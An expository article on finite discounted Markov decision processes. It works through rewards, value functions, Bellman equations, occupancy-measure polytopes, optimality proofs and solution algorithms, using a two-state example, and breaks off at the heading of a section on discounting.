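# Reward, value and the optimal policy in Markov decision processes

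## How does a reward give every policy a value?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions made under uncertainty. At each step, an agent is in some state and chooses an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s. It is named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Once the agent's rule for choosing actions is fixed, the states of an MDP form such a process, called a Markov chain. Economists, ecologists and telecommunications engineers use MDPs, as do researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards it receives.

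A reward function assigns a number to a single step. People usually want to compare policies, which are whole ways of behaving over many steps, with results that depend partly on chance. Calculating a policy's value from the rewards takes some elementary probability and a system of linear equations. Most questions about what a reward can express depend on the details of this calculation.

### The parts of the model

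An MDP has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, a discount factor γ, and a starting state (or a distribution μ over starting states). The environment is everything except the reward, and some papers call it a controlled Markov process. The sets of states and actions are finite here, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls "the simplest setup where interesting things happen".

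The reward may depend on the state, the action and the next state. If it depends on nothing further back, it is a Markov reward. Many authors leave out the next state as well, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why they can. Replace R(s, a, s′) by its average over the next state,

R(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′), summed over s′,

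and every expected total stays as it was. The catch is that the average depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose an action pays 5 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. At an 80 per cent chance of success the averaged reward is 4. If the chance drops to 50 per cent the average is 2.5, and anyone who carried the 4 over into the new environment would have changed the goal without noticing. Inside a single environment the shorter form R(s, a) loses nothing.

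A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the most general case, the rule maps the history of all states and actions so far to a probability for each action. A stationary policy depends only on the present state. A policy is deterministic if it never randomises. With n states and k actions, there are kⁿ stationary deterministic policies, which is a finite number, but ten states and two actions already give 1,024. "Policy" will mean a stationary policy unless the text explicitly refers to the history.

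The example has two states, A and B, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other. Staying gives a reward of 1 in A and 2 in B, and moving gives 0. Both actions always succeed. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent starts in A, where it can stay and collect 1 per step, or give up one step's reward to reach B and collect 2 per step by staying there. There are four deterministic policies: "always stay", "move from A, stay in B", "stay in A, move from B", and "always move".

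### Reward, return and value

Let an agent loose in an environment and it produces a trajectory, an endless sequence of states and actions with a reward at each step. The return G of the trajectory is the discounted sum of those rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes two purposes for it. The first is to keep the return finite, since bounded rewards weighted by powers of γ cannot add up to infinity. In the example, no return can exceed 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The second is to make early rewards count for more than late ones. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Other ways of weighting rewards over time can change which policy is best.

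In the example, "always stay" collects 1 at every step, so its return from A is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. "Move from A, stay in B" collects 0 at the first step and 2 at every later step, so its return from A is 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 18.

These returns are the same on every run because neither the policies nor the environment involve chance, which makes it easy to confuse the return with the value. Suppose instead that an agent tosses a fair coin at every step to decide whether to stay or move. If it moves to B at once and then stays for a very long time, its return is close to 18. If it keeps moving back and forth, its return is close to 0. The value of this policy from A is the expected return over all possible runs, which is 7.25, though no single run needs to have that return.

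Chance in the environment has the same effect even when the policy is deterministic. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an action in a neutral state leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead directly back to the neutral state. The value of the neutral state is pγ/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9 and p = 0.8, this is about 3.79, but the return of a single run can be anywhere between 0 and 4.74.

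Each step has a reward, each trajectory has a return, and each policy has a value. Grand-Clément emphasizes that the return, a discounted sum of rewards, is a random variable. A policy's value is the expectation of that variable and leaves out everything else about its distribution. This is harmless for someone who cares only about averages, but someone who dislikes risk loses information they need.

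The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s, whatever the policy would have chosen there, and follows the policy afterwards. The start value J(π) of a policy π is the expected return from the starting state, or the average of V over μ if the start is random. V and Q are tables of numbers, but J is a single number for each policy, so we rank policies by J. The ranking from worst to best, including ties, is called the policy ordering.

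### The Bellman equation for a fixed policy

Nobody computes values by averaging over infinite trajectories. The return has a recursive form: it equals the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step onwards. Take expectations on both sides, starting from state s. The first reward contributes its average under the policy; write R(s) for that. The rest contributes γ times the expected return from wherever the agent lands. If it lands in s′, that expected return is just V(s′), since neither the environment nor a stationary policy has any memory of how the agent got there. Writing P(s′ | s) for the probability of going from s to s′ under the policy gives the Bellman equation:

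V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′), summed over s′.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) splits the Bellman equation for a policy into two "consistency equations" that include action values explicitly. The state value is the average of the action values under the policy, V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a). Each action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

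Each state has one equation, so the example gives two equations in two unknowns. For "always stay" they are V(A) = 1 + 0.9 V(A) and V(B) = 2 + 0.9 V(B), so V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 20. For "move from A, stay in B" the equation for B is unchanged and the equation for A becomes V(A) = 0 + 0.9 V(B), so V(A) = 18. If the agent stays in A and moves from B, then V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the agent always moves, it never receives a reward, so both values are 0.

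| Policy | V(A) | V(B) | Start value J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Move from A, stay in B | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| Stay in A, move from B | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Always move | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same method works for the coin-tossing policy. Its average rewards are R(A) = 0.5 and R(B) = 1, and from either state the agent is equally likely to be in A or B next. Let m be the average of V(A) and V(B). Then V(A) = 0.5 + 0.9m and V(B) = 1 + 0.9m. Averaging these gives m = 0.75 + 0.9m, so m = 7.5 and V(A) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 7.25, the value given earlier.

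Action values measure the effect of departing from a policy for one step, which the table does not include. Under "always stay", Q(A, stay) is 10 and Q(A, move) is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, so moving once from A and then always staying would gain 8. Comparisons like this are used to find the best policy.

For larger problems it helps to stack the equations. Let V and R be columns with one entry per state and let P be the table of probabilities P(s′ | s), one row for each s. The Bellman equation becomes V = R + γP V, or (I − γP)V = R, where I is the identity matrix. If the matrix on the left has an inverse, the solution is

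V = (I − γP)⁻¹R.

For the policy "move from A, stay in B", both rows of P are (0, 1), because the agent is always in B at the next step. Then I − γP has rows (1, −0.9) and (0, 0.1), and its inverse has rows (1, 9) and (0, 10). Multiplying the inverse by R = (0, 2) gives a value of 18 for A and 20 for B.

The matrix I − γP has an inverse whenever γ < 1, and Belomestny and colleagues give a short proof. Let x be any column that is not all zeros, and let m be the size of its largest entry, ignoring signs. Every entry of Px is a weighted average of entries of x, so no entry of Px is larger than m in size, and no entry of γPx is larger than γm. In the position where x has its largest entry, x − γPx is therefore at least (1 − γ)m in size, which is more than zero because γ < 1. So I − γP sends no nonzero column to zero, and a square matrix with this property has an inverse. Every policy therefore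 has exactly one V that satisfies its Bellman equation. At γ = 1, the matrix sends a column of identical nonzero entries to zero, so it has no inverse.

A second proof also provides an algorithm. The algorithm starts from any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and uses the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ, so the guesses converge to a single fixed point. For the policy "move from A, stay in B", a first guess of (0, 0) leads to (0, 2), then (1.8, 3.8), then (3.42, 5.42). After k rounds both numbers are too low by 20 × 0.9ᵏ, which is about 0.1 after fifty rounds. Convergence is slower when the discount factor is closer to 1, which is one reason far-sighted problems take more computation to solve.

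### Occupancy measures

The top row of the inverse matrix above, (1, 9), gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state for an agent that starts in A. This is because the inverse is the sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, and the entries of Pᵗ are the probabilities of being in each state after t steps. The agent makes one undiscounted visit to A, at the start, and its discounted visits to B add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.

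Count state–action pairs in the same way and the result is the occupancy measure of the policy:

ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × (probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

For "move from A, stay in B" it puts weight 1 on moving from A, weight 9 on staying in B, and 0 on the other two pairs. The weights always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a second convention that is about as common. It multiplies every weight by 1 − γ, so that the weights add up to 1 and can be read as relative frequencies, here 0.1 and 0.9. The two conventions are equivalent, but their formulas differ by that factor.

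The start value is the expectation of a discounted sum of rewards. Since the sum converges, its order can change: first collect all the steps at which the agent is in s and takes a, then add over the pairs. Each pair contributes its reward times its discounted number of visits, so

J(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a), summed over all pairs.

In the example, J = 1 × 0 + 9 × 2 = 18, which matches the result from the Bellman equation. Skalse and Abate describe this as splitting J into two stages. First, the policy and the environment determine ρ, independently of the reward. Then the reward supplies the coefficients used to compute J from ρ.

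J is therefore linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles every start value, and adding two reward functions adds their start values. Under any reward function, "move from A, stay in B" has start value R(A, move) + 9 R(B, stay), and "always stay" has start value 10 R(A, stay). Raising the reward for staying in A from 1 to 3 would raise the start value of "always stay" to 30 and leave that of the other policy at 18.

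J is also linear in ρ, although it is not linear in the policy. Suppose an agent chooses at random at each step between two policies, "stay in A, move from B", worth 10, and "move from A, stay in B", worth 18, and picks the second with probability x. The Bellman equation then gives J = 10 − 19x + 27x². At x = ½, J is 7.25, which is worse than either policy alone. The mixture does badly because each policy works only if the agent keeps following it, and here the first policy undoes half of the moves made under the second. Grand-Clément explains that, in general, J need not be concave in the policy because probabilities from different steps multiply, so the ordinary tools for maximising concave functions do not apply.

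Averaging the occupancy measures of the same two policies instead gives the average of their values. The first policy has weight 10 on staying in A. The second has weight 1 on moving from A and 9 on staying in B. Their average has weight 5 on staying in A, 0.5 on moving from A and 4.5 on staying in B, so J = 5 + 9 = 14, the average of 10 and 18. An agent gets this mixture by tossing a fair coin once at the start to choose a policy and then always following it.

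### The shape of the achievable set

Not every set of weights is an occupancy measure. Visits to a state have to come from somewhere: either the agent starts there or it arrives from a previous step, one factor of γ later. For every state s′,

Σ ρ(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a),

where the left side adds over actions and the right side over all pairs. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls this the discounted flow-conservation constraint, and the comparison with water in pipes is a fair one, with a leak of 1 − γ at each step.

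Any nonnegative weights ρ that satisfy the constraints are the occupancy measure of some policy. In state s, this policy takes action a with probability ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, b), where the sum runs over all actions b. In states with no weight, it can act in any way. Its occupancy measure is ρ because the states' total weights satisfy the same linear system as the policy's true visit counts. The system's matrix is I − γP with rows and columns exchanged, which has an inverse, so there is only one solution. The recovery formula in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) has an extra factor of 1 − γ, which must be a slip, because the action probabilities would then not add up to 1. For the halfway mixture above, dividing the weights without that factor gives a policy that stays in A with probability 5/5.5, or 10/11, always stays in B, and has a start value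 of 14.

The derivation of the flow constraints doesn't assume that the policy is stationary. A policy that depends on its entire history also has an occupancy measure that satisfies them, so some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure and the same J. Under a Markov reward, using the history therefore can't achieve a higher start value than a stationary policy can.

The constraints are linear equations and inequalities, and the total weight is fixed, so the achievable occupancy measures form a convex polytope: a bounded, flat-sided solid, possibly in many dimensions, that contains the straight line between any two of its points. With n states and k actions there are nk weights and n equations, which leaves n(k − 1) dimensions. For the example that is two, so the polytope can be drawn on paper. Let x be the weight on moving from A and y the weight on moving from B. The constraints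 then fix the rest:

ρ(A, stay) = 10(1 − x + 0.9y) and ρ(B, stay) = 10(0.9x − y).

All four weights must be at least zero, and the points (x, y) that satisfy this form a triangle. Its corners are (0, 0), where the agent stays in A for ever; (1, 0), the policy "move from A, stay in B"; and about (5.26, 4.74), the policy "always move". Substituting into the formula for J gives 10 + 8x − 11y, a tilted plane over the triangle with heights 10, 18 and 0 at these corners.

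Four deterministic policies share three corners because two of them, "always stay" and "stay in A, move from B", have the same occupancy measure. They differ only in what the agent would do in B, and an agent that starts in A and stays there never reaches B. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that, in general, changing a policy in a state that it reaches with probability 0 does not change its occupancy measure. Two different policies that both reach every state have different occupancy measures.

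This match between corners and deterministic policies holds in general, not just in the example. Karwowski and colleagues describe the achievable set as the convex hull of the deterministic policies' points, the smallest convex set that contains them all, and *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that these points are exactly the corners. The first half of the proof shows that every deterministic policy's measure is a corner. If such a measure were a mixture of two others, both would have weight 0 wherever it does, because weights cannot be negative and cancel. Both would then choose the same action as the deterministic policy in every state they visit, so all three measures would coincide. The second half shows that every corner is a deterministic policy's measure. For any corner, some linear function has its maximum over the polytope there and nowhere else,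 and the coefficients of that function define a reward. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, a standard result about optimal values, so the corner must be that policy's measure.

Picking the best policy for a given reward therefore means maximising a linear function over a convex polytope, which is a linear programming problem. Changing the reward changes the linear function but not the polytope.

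### Any function can be a value function

It is tempting to think that a table of values carries the mark of the reward behind it, so that some tables would make sense as values and others would not. For a single fixed policy this is false. Choose any function v on the states, by any method, and turn the Bellman equation round:

R(s) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s) v(s′), or in short R(s) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

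With this reward, v satisfies the policy's Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so v is the policy's value function. For the policy "move from A, stay in B" and the arbitrary values v(A) = 7 and v(B) = −3, the recipe gives R(A) = 7 + 2.7 = 9.7 and R(B) = −3 + 2.7 = −0.3. From B, a reward of −0.3 at every step is worth −3 after discounting, and from A the value is 9.7 + 0.9 × (−3) = 7. Skalse and Abate argue in the other direction, using this one-to-one match between value functions and rewards on states to prove that I − γP has an inverse.

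The match between rewards and values depends on the policy. If the reward is still 9.7 in A and −0.3 in B, whatever the action, but the policy changes to "always stay", the value of A rises from 7 to 97. For "always stay" to have values of 7 in A and −3 in B, the reward would have to be 0.7 in A and −0.3 in B.

Action values behave in the same way. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) writes the reward as an invertible operator applied to Q, so for a fixed policy any table of action values comes from exactly one reward R(s, a). State values determine less about the reward, because they depend only on the average reward in each state under the policy. Rewards for actions that the policy never takes don't affect them.

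Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove something stronger in a modified setting. There the agent earns a bonus at each step for acting unpredictably, equal to a constant λ times the entropy of its action probabilities (a standard measure of randomness). Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v. Then exactly one reward makes the policy optimal and v its value function:

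R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

In the earlier coin-tosser example with v = (7, −3), staying in A gives a reward of 0.7 and moving from A gives 9.7, apart from the constant λ log ½, which cancels against the bonus for randomness. Moving gives 9 more reward but leads to a state whose value is 10 lower, or 9 lower after discounting. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two actions, and the bonus makes a fair coin toss optimal. Someone who sees the whole optimal policy learns nothing from it about the value function.

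Every policy therefore has a value function, and almost any table of numbers can be a value function. But using the same reward for all policies restricts their start values, which must be the heights of a single plane over the polytope of occupancy measures. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 deterministic policies, but the polytope has at most ten dimensions, so eleven numbers determine all their start values. In the two-state example, no reward can give "always stay" and "stay in A, move from B" different start values, because the two policies have the same occupancy measure.

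## How does the best policy follow from the reward?

A fixed reward gives each policy a value from every state, and one policy can be better than another from some states but worse from others. For example, one policy might be worth 18 from state A and 9 from state B, and another 10 from A and 20 from B. In a finite discounted MDP, some policy always has the highest value from every state at once, and it needs neither memory nor randomness. In the example, it would be worth at least 18 from A and at least 20 from B. Grand-Clément calls this result the "fundamental theorem of MDPs". Its proof leads directly to the usual methods for computing such a policy.

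### The Bellman optimality equation

Under a fixed policy, the value of a state is the average of its action values. An agent that is free to choose would take the largest action value instead, which suggests the equation

V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)], with the sum over s′.

This is the Bellman optimality equation. There is again one equation per state, but the maximum makes the system nonlinear, so inverting a matrix no longer solves it. In the two-state example the equations are

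V(A) = max(1 + 0.9 V(A), 0.9 V(B)) and V(B) = max(2 + 0.9 V(B), 0.9 V(A)).

The values V(A) = 18 and V(B) = 20 solve the Bellman optimality equations. Staying in A would give 1 + 16.2 = 17.2, less than the 18 from moving. Moving from B would give 16.2, less than the 20 from staying.

We still have to prove that the Bellman optimality equation has a solution for every MDP, that the solution is unique, and that its entries are the values of some policy. Let Tv be the table produced by putting a table v into the equation's right-hand side. A solution is then a fixed point of T, meaning a table that T leaves unchanged. For a policy π, let Tπ be the same operation with the average under π in place of the maximum. The value function of π is the only fixed point of Tπ.

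### Proof of the main theorem

T is a contraction, which means that applying it to any two tables brings them closer together. Suppose v and w differ by at most d in every state. The expression in square brackets contains γ times a weighted average of the table's entries, so for any state and action, its values under v and w differ by at most γd. Taking the maximum over actions cannot increase this difference. If a is the best action according to v, then the maximum under v is at most γd more than the bracket for a under w, which is no greater than the maximum under w. The same holds with v and w exchanged, so Tv and Tw differ by at most γd in every state.

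If we apply T repeatedly to any table and the first step changes it by at most d, the later steps change it by at most γd, γ²d and so on. These changes have a finite sum, so the tables converge to a limit v\*, and Tv\* = v\*. This fixed point is unique, because T would leave any two fixed points unchanged while shrinking the distance between them by the factor γ, which is possible only if that distance is zero.

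A policy π is greedy for v\* if, in each state, it takes an action that maximises the bracketed expression evaluated at v\*. With finitely many actions, such a policy always exists. Because π takes a maximising action in every state, Tπv\* = Tv\* = v\*, so v\* satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation of π. The only solution to that equation is the value function of π, so v\* is the value function of π.

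No policy does better, even one that uses its whole history. In Grand-Clément's argument, an agent in state s plays one step and then quits, with a final payment of v\*(s′) if it lands in s′. Whatever the agent has seen before and however it chooses, its expected total is an average of the bracketed terms in the Bellman equation, none of which exceeds v\*(s). Replacing the final payment with another step of play and a later payment therefore never raises the expected total. After H steps, the expected discounted rewards plus γᴴ times the expected payment are at most v\*(s). As H grows, the payment term tends to zero and the rewards add up to the policy's value from s, so that value is at most v\*(s).

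So v\*(s) is the highest value that any policy has from s, and v\* is the optimal value function, usually written V\*. The greedy policy achieves this value from every state. This policy is stationary and deterministic, and its construction does not use the starting distribution.

### Improving a policy step by step

The proof builds the best policy from V\*, but an agent can also start with any policy and use its values to look for a better one. Let π be a policy with state values V and action values Q. Suppose another policy π′ picks, in every state s, an action whose Q is at least V(s). By the policy improvement theorem, π′ then has at least the value V(s) from every s, and strictly more wherever its action has a Q above V(s).

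This needs a proof because Q measures the effect of departing from π only once, whereas π′ departs from it permanently, and perhaps in many states. By assumption, applying Tπ′ to V lowers no entry. Raising the entries of a table never lowers the result of applying Tπ′, because the weights are probabilities and so can't be negative. A second application therefore lowers no entry either, and the same holds for every later one. The tables converge to the value function of π′, which is therefore at least as high in every state as the table after one application. The entries of that table are the action values Q(s, π′(s)), so wherever Q(s, π′(s)) exceeds V(s), the value of π′ does too.

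If no action in any state has a Q-value above V(s), then V satisfies the optimality equation and must be V\*. A policy is therefore optimal from every state if no one-step departure improves it.

Grand-Clément points out that a policy can be suboptimal even when no single change of action raises its start value J. For example, "stay in A, move from B" has J = 10 when the agent starts in A. Changing only the action in A gives "always move", which lowers J to 0. Changing only the action in B gives "always stay", which leaves J at 10, although V(B) rises from 9 to 20. Making both changes raises J to 18.

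### Three ways to compute it

Value iteration applies T repeatedly, as in the proof. Starting from zero in the two-state example, it gives:

| Sweep | Staying in A | Moving from A | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 5.42 |
| 4 | 4.08 | 4.88 | 4.88 | 6.88 |

After k sweeps from zero, the table holds the most that an agent can expect to collect in k steps. With two steps left, giving up a reward in A to reach B yields slightly less than staying. With three steps left it yields more, so the greedy action in A changes from stay to move at the third sweep and doesn't change again. The values take much longer to settle and are still about 2.4 too low after twenty sweeps. From the third sweep on, they match the values from the earlier iteration for the fixed policy "move from A, stay in B".

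Grand-Clément shows that if every entry of a table is within ε of V\*, the greedy policy for that table loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ) from any state. At γ = 0.9 this bound is 18ε, and the example comes very close to it. If the estimate for A is 0.45 too high and the estimate for B is 0.45 too low, staying in A appears to be worth 17.605 and moving 17.595. The greedy agent therefore stays, and its value from A falls from 18 to 10, a loss of 8 against a bound of 8.1.

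Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, alternates between evaluating a policy exactly and switching to the greedy actions. If the first policy is "always stay", its values are 10 in A and 20 in B. Moving has an action value of 18 from A and 9 from B, so the new policy is "move from A, stay in B", with values 18 and 20. Under this policy, staying in A has an action value of 17.2 and moving from B has 16.2. Both are below the current values, so the policy doesn't change and the algorithm stops. It always stops, because each round before the last strictly improves some value and there are finitely many deterministic policies.

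The remaining method is linear programming, over either values or occupancy measures. Over occupancy measures, the programme is

maximise Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a), subject to ρ ≥ 0 and the flow constraints.

In the example, the solution is the highest corner of the triangle, which belongs to "move from A, stay in B".

The programme over values minimises Σ V(s) subject to V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state and action. These constraints require V to be at least TV in every state. Applying T repeatedly to such a table never raises any entry, and the tables converge to V\*. V\* is therefore the lowest table that the constraints allow, in every entry at once, so minimising the sum finds it.

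Minimising the start value alone is risky, as Grand-Clément warns, because it leaves the values of some states undetermined. If the agent starts in B, the programme fixes V(B) at 20 but lets V(A) be anything from 18 to 22.2. At 22.2, moving from B looks as good as staying, and staying looks best in A. An agent that breaks the tie by moving goes to A and stays there, which is worth 9 instead of 20. Minimising a sum that gives every state's value a positive weight prevents this.

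### How much computation it takes

One sweep of value iteration takes on the order of n²k arithmetic operations for n states and k actions, and the number of sweeps grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ). Linear programming solves the problem exactly rather than approximately. Pérez (2026) notes in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that it decides in polynomial time whether any policy reaches a given value. This decision problem is also P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, so using many processors probably won't reduce the running time dramatically.

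The classical polynomial bounds depend on how many digits the input has. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that the ellipsoid method, the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, needs more operations when the numbers are longer, and each operation is also slower. A strongly polynomial algorithm needs a number of operations bounded by a polynomial in n and k alone, and the numbers it handles stay reasonably short. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, recount that for MDPs with a fixed discount factor, Ye found a strongly polynomial algorithm in 2005 and proved in 2011 that policy iteration is one too. These bounds grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so they left open the case where γ is part of the input.

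In that case policy iteration can be very slow. In *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) construct environments without chance, with at most two actions per state, where the successive policies step through the binary numbers in order. The number of rounds is therefore exponential in the number of states. The construction needs a discount factor whose distance from 1 shrinks at least as fast as 4⁻ⁿ. An older rule, due to George Dantzig, switches only the action with the largest gain across all states, then evaluates the new policy. In environments without chance, it needs only polynomially many rounds, whatever the discount factor.

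For stochastic environments, a general answer came from linear programming. On 20 October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) still described a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programmes as "an outstanding open question". OpenAI released one five weeks later, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The programme for an MDP has n variables and nk constraints, and its coefficients can be computed from P, R and γ in a few operations. Every finite discounted MDP can therefore be solved in strongly polynomial time, however close γ is to 1.

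Kalai also reports that OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a polytope. Occupancy polytopes do have short paths, because two deterministic policies differ in at most n states, and changing the action in one state either moves along an edge or leaves the occupancy measure unchanged. The best corner is therefore at most n edges from any other, though the hard part is knowing which edges to take.

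### Ties and mixtures

V\* is unique because a contraction has only one fixed point, but there can be more than one optimal policy because several actions can share the maximum. If the reward for staying in A rises from 1 to 1.8, staying is worth 1.8 + 0.9 × 18 = 18, the same as moving. An agent then gets a value of 18 whether it moves at once, stays in A for seven steps and then moves, or tosses a coin each time it is in A, provided that it stays in B once it gets there.

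A stationary policy is optimal from every state if and only if, in each state, it uses only actions with the maximum action value. If a policy has the value V\*(s) from every state s, then V\*(s) is the average of its action values in s, weighted by the policy's probabilities. None of these action values exceeds V\*(s), so the average can equal V\*(s) only if every action with positive probability has the value V\*(s). Conversely, a policy that uses only maximising actions satisfies TπV\* = V\*, and V\* is its value function.

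A policy is therefore optimal from every state exactly when it takes only optimal actions in each state. It can choose among them with any probabilities, set independently for each state. Zhong and Ye describe the optimal policies this way for robust MDPs, which guard against uncertain transitions and include ordinary MDPs as a special case. If "always stay" and "always move" were both optimal from every state in a two-state problem, the other two deterministic policies would be optimal as well. An optimal policy that randomises is never the only optimal policy, because always taking one of its actions does equally well. The coin toss that was optimal in the setting of Cao and colleagues is not a counterexample, because their entropy bonus depends on the action probabilities and so is not a reward R(s, a).

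Averaging policies that are optimal only from the start state can produce a worse policy. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, action 1 leads from the start to a left-hand state and action 2 to a right-hand state. From the left-hand state, action 1 leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and action 2 leads to a bad state, which gives no reward. From the right-hand state, the two actions are swapped. "Always 1" and "always 2" both reach the good state, and at γ = 0.9 both have a value of 8.1. However, each would choose the wrong action in the state it never visits. Averaging their action probabilities in each state gives a policy that can visit either state and chooses the wrong action there half the time, so its value is 4.05.

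Tossing one coin at the start to choose between the two policies keeps the full 8.1, because this averages their occupancy measures instead. The set of optimal occupancy measures is always convex. It is a corner, an edge or a larger face of the polytope, or the whole polytope if every policy is optimal.

### The shape of the achievable value functions

Unlike the set of occupancy measures, the set of value functions need not be convex. In the original two-state example, each stationary policy can be plotted as a point with V(A) on the horizontal axis and V(B) on the vertical axis. The deterministic policies are at (0, 0), (10, 9), (10, 20) and (18, 20). If the behaviour in B stays fixed and the probability of moving from A varies, the point moves along a straight line. Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues (2019), in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this holds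 in general for policies that differ in a single state. They also prove that the whole set is a polytope in a loose sense, meaning a finite union of convex pieces.

In the example, the line for agents that always stay in A runs straight up from (10, 9) to (10, 20), and the line for agents that always move from A runs from (0, 0) to (18, 20). They cross at about (10, 11.1). The achievable points fill two triangles that meet at the crossing, forming a bow tie. The lower triangle's other corners are (0, 0) and (10, 9), and the upper triangle's are (10, 20) and (18, 20). At the crossing, the agent stays in B with probability about 0.70, which makes B worth 11.1. Moving from A is then worth 0.9 × 11.1 = 10, the same as staying, so the agent's choice in A makes no difference to either value.

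The point halfway between (10, 9) and (18, 20) is (14, 14.5), which is outside both triangles, so no stationary policy has these values. An agent has them if it chooses between the two policies by a single fair coin toss at the start and then keeps to its choice. A stationary policy can match this mixture from one starting distribution without matching it from every state. For example, the stationary policy with the same occupancy measure for a start in A is also worth 14 from A, but it always stays in B, so it is worth 20 from B instead of 14.5.

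Although the shape is odd, its upper right corner, (18, 20), is at least as high as every other point in both coordinates. That corner is V\*, and by the main theorem, every finite discounted MDP has such a point.

### Where the theorem stops

A state with infinitely many actions may have no best action. Suppose there is a single state in which action n gives reward 1 − 1/n, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. With γ = 0.9, always taking action n has value 10 − 10/n, so policies can get arbitrarily close to a value of 10, but none reaches it. V\* still exists as the least upper bound of the policies' values, and some policy comes within any chosen distance of it. The proof fails only at the step that picks a maximising action.

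More of the theorem fails when states are hidden. In a partially observable MDP, as Belomestny and colleagues define it, the agent receives observations that depend on the state but may not reveal it. Suppose an agent in the two-state example knows that it starts in A but afterwards cannot tell A from B. If it can count steps, it moves once, stays from then on and collects the full 18. Without memory, it must use the same action probabilities at every step. Always staying gives 10 and always moving gives 0. Its best policy is to move with a probability of about 8 per cent, which gives 11.9. So memory helps here, and without it the best random policy is strictly better than any deterministic one.

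Restricting the policies has the same effect even when the agent sees the state perfectly. The agent might use a neural network too small to represent different behaviour in similar states, or a rule might require the same action probabilities in A and B. Under that rule, no policy is best from both states. From A, the best policy is still to move about 8 per cent of the time. From B, the best policy is always to stay, which is worth 20, while the policy that is best from A is worth only 15.6.

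### Optimal policies and learned policies

The reward, the environment and the discount factor together determine which policies are optimal, but the policy a learning algorithm produces also depends on the algorithm. The methods above all assume that the transition probabilities are known. Belomestny and colleagues explain that in reinforcement learning the agent starts without knowing them and has to learn from interaction, so researchers often measure its regret, the reward it loses by not following an optimal policy from the start.

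Even exact information about J is not always enough to find the best policy. Many algorithms repeatedly adjust the action probabilities in whatever direction raises J fastest. Suppose such an algorithm starts with the policy "stay in A, move from B", and every run begins in A. Raising the probability of moving from A lowers J, at an initial rate of 19 per unit of probability, because the agent would waste a step in B and come straight back. Changing the behaviour in B has no effect on J, because the agent never gets there. The algorithm therefore makes no adjustment, and J stays at 10.

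If some runs begin in B, staying in B immediately raises J. Once the agent stays there more than about 70 per cent of the time, moving from A also raises J, and the algorithm can climb to the optimal policy. The reward and the policy that is optimal from every state are the same whether or not any runs begin in B.

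## How does the weight given to the future change which policy is best?

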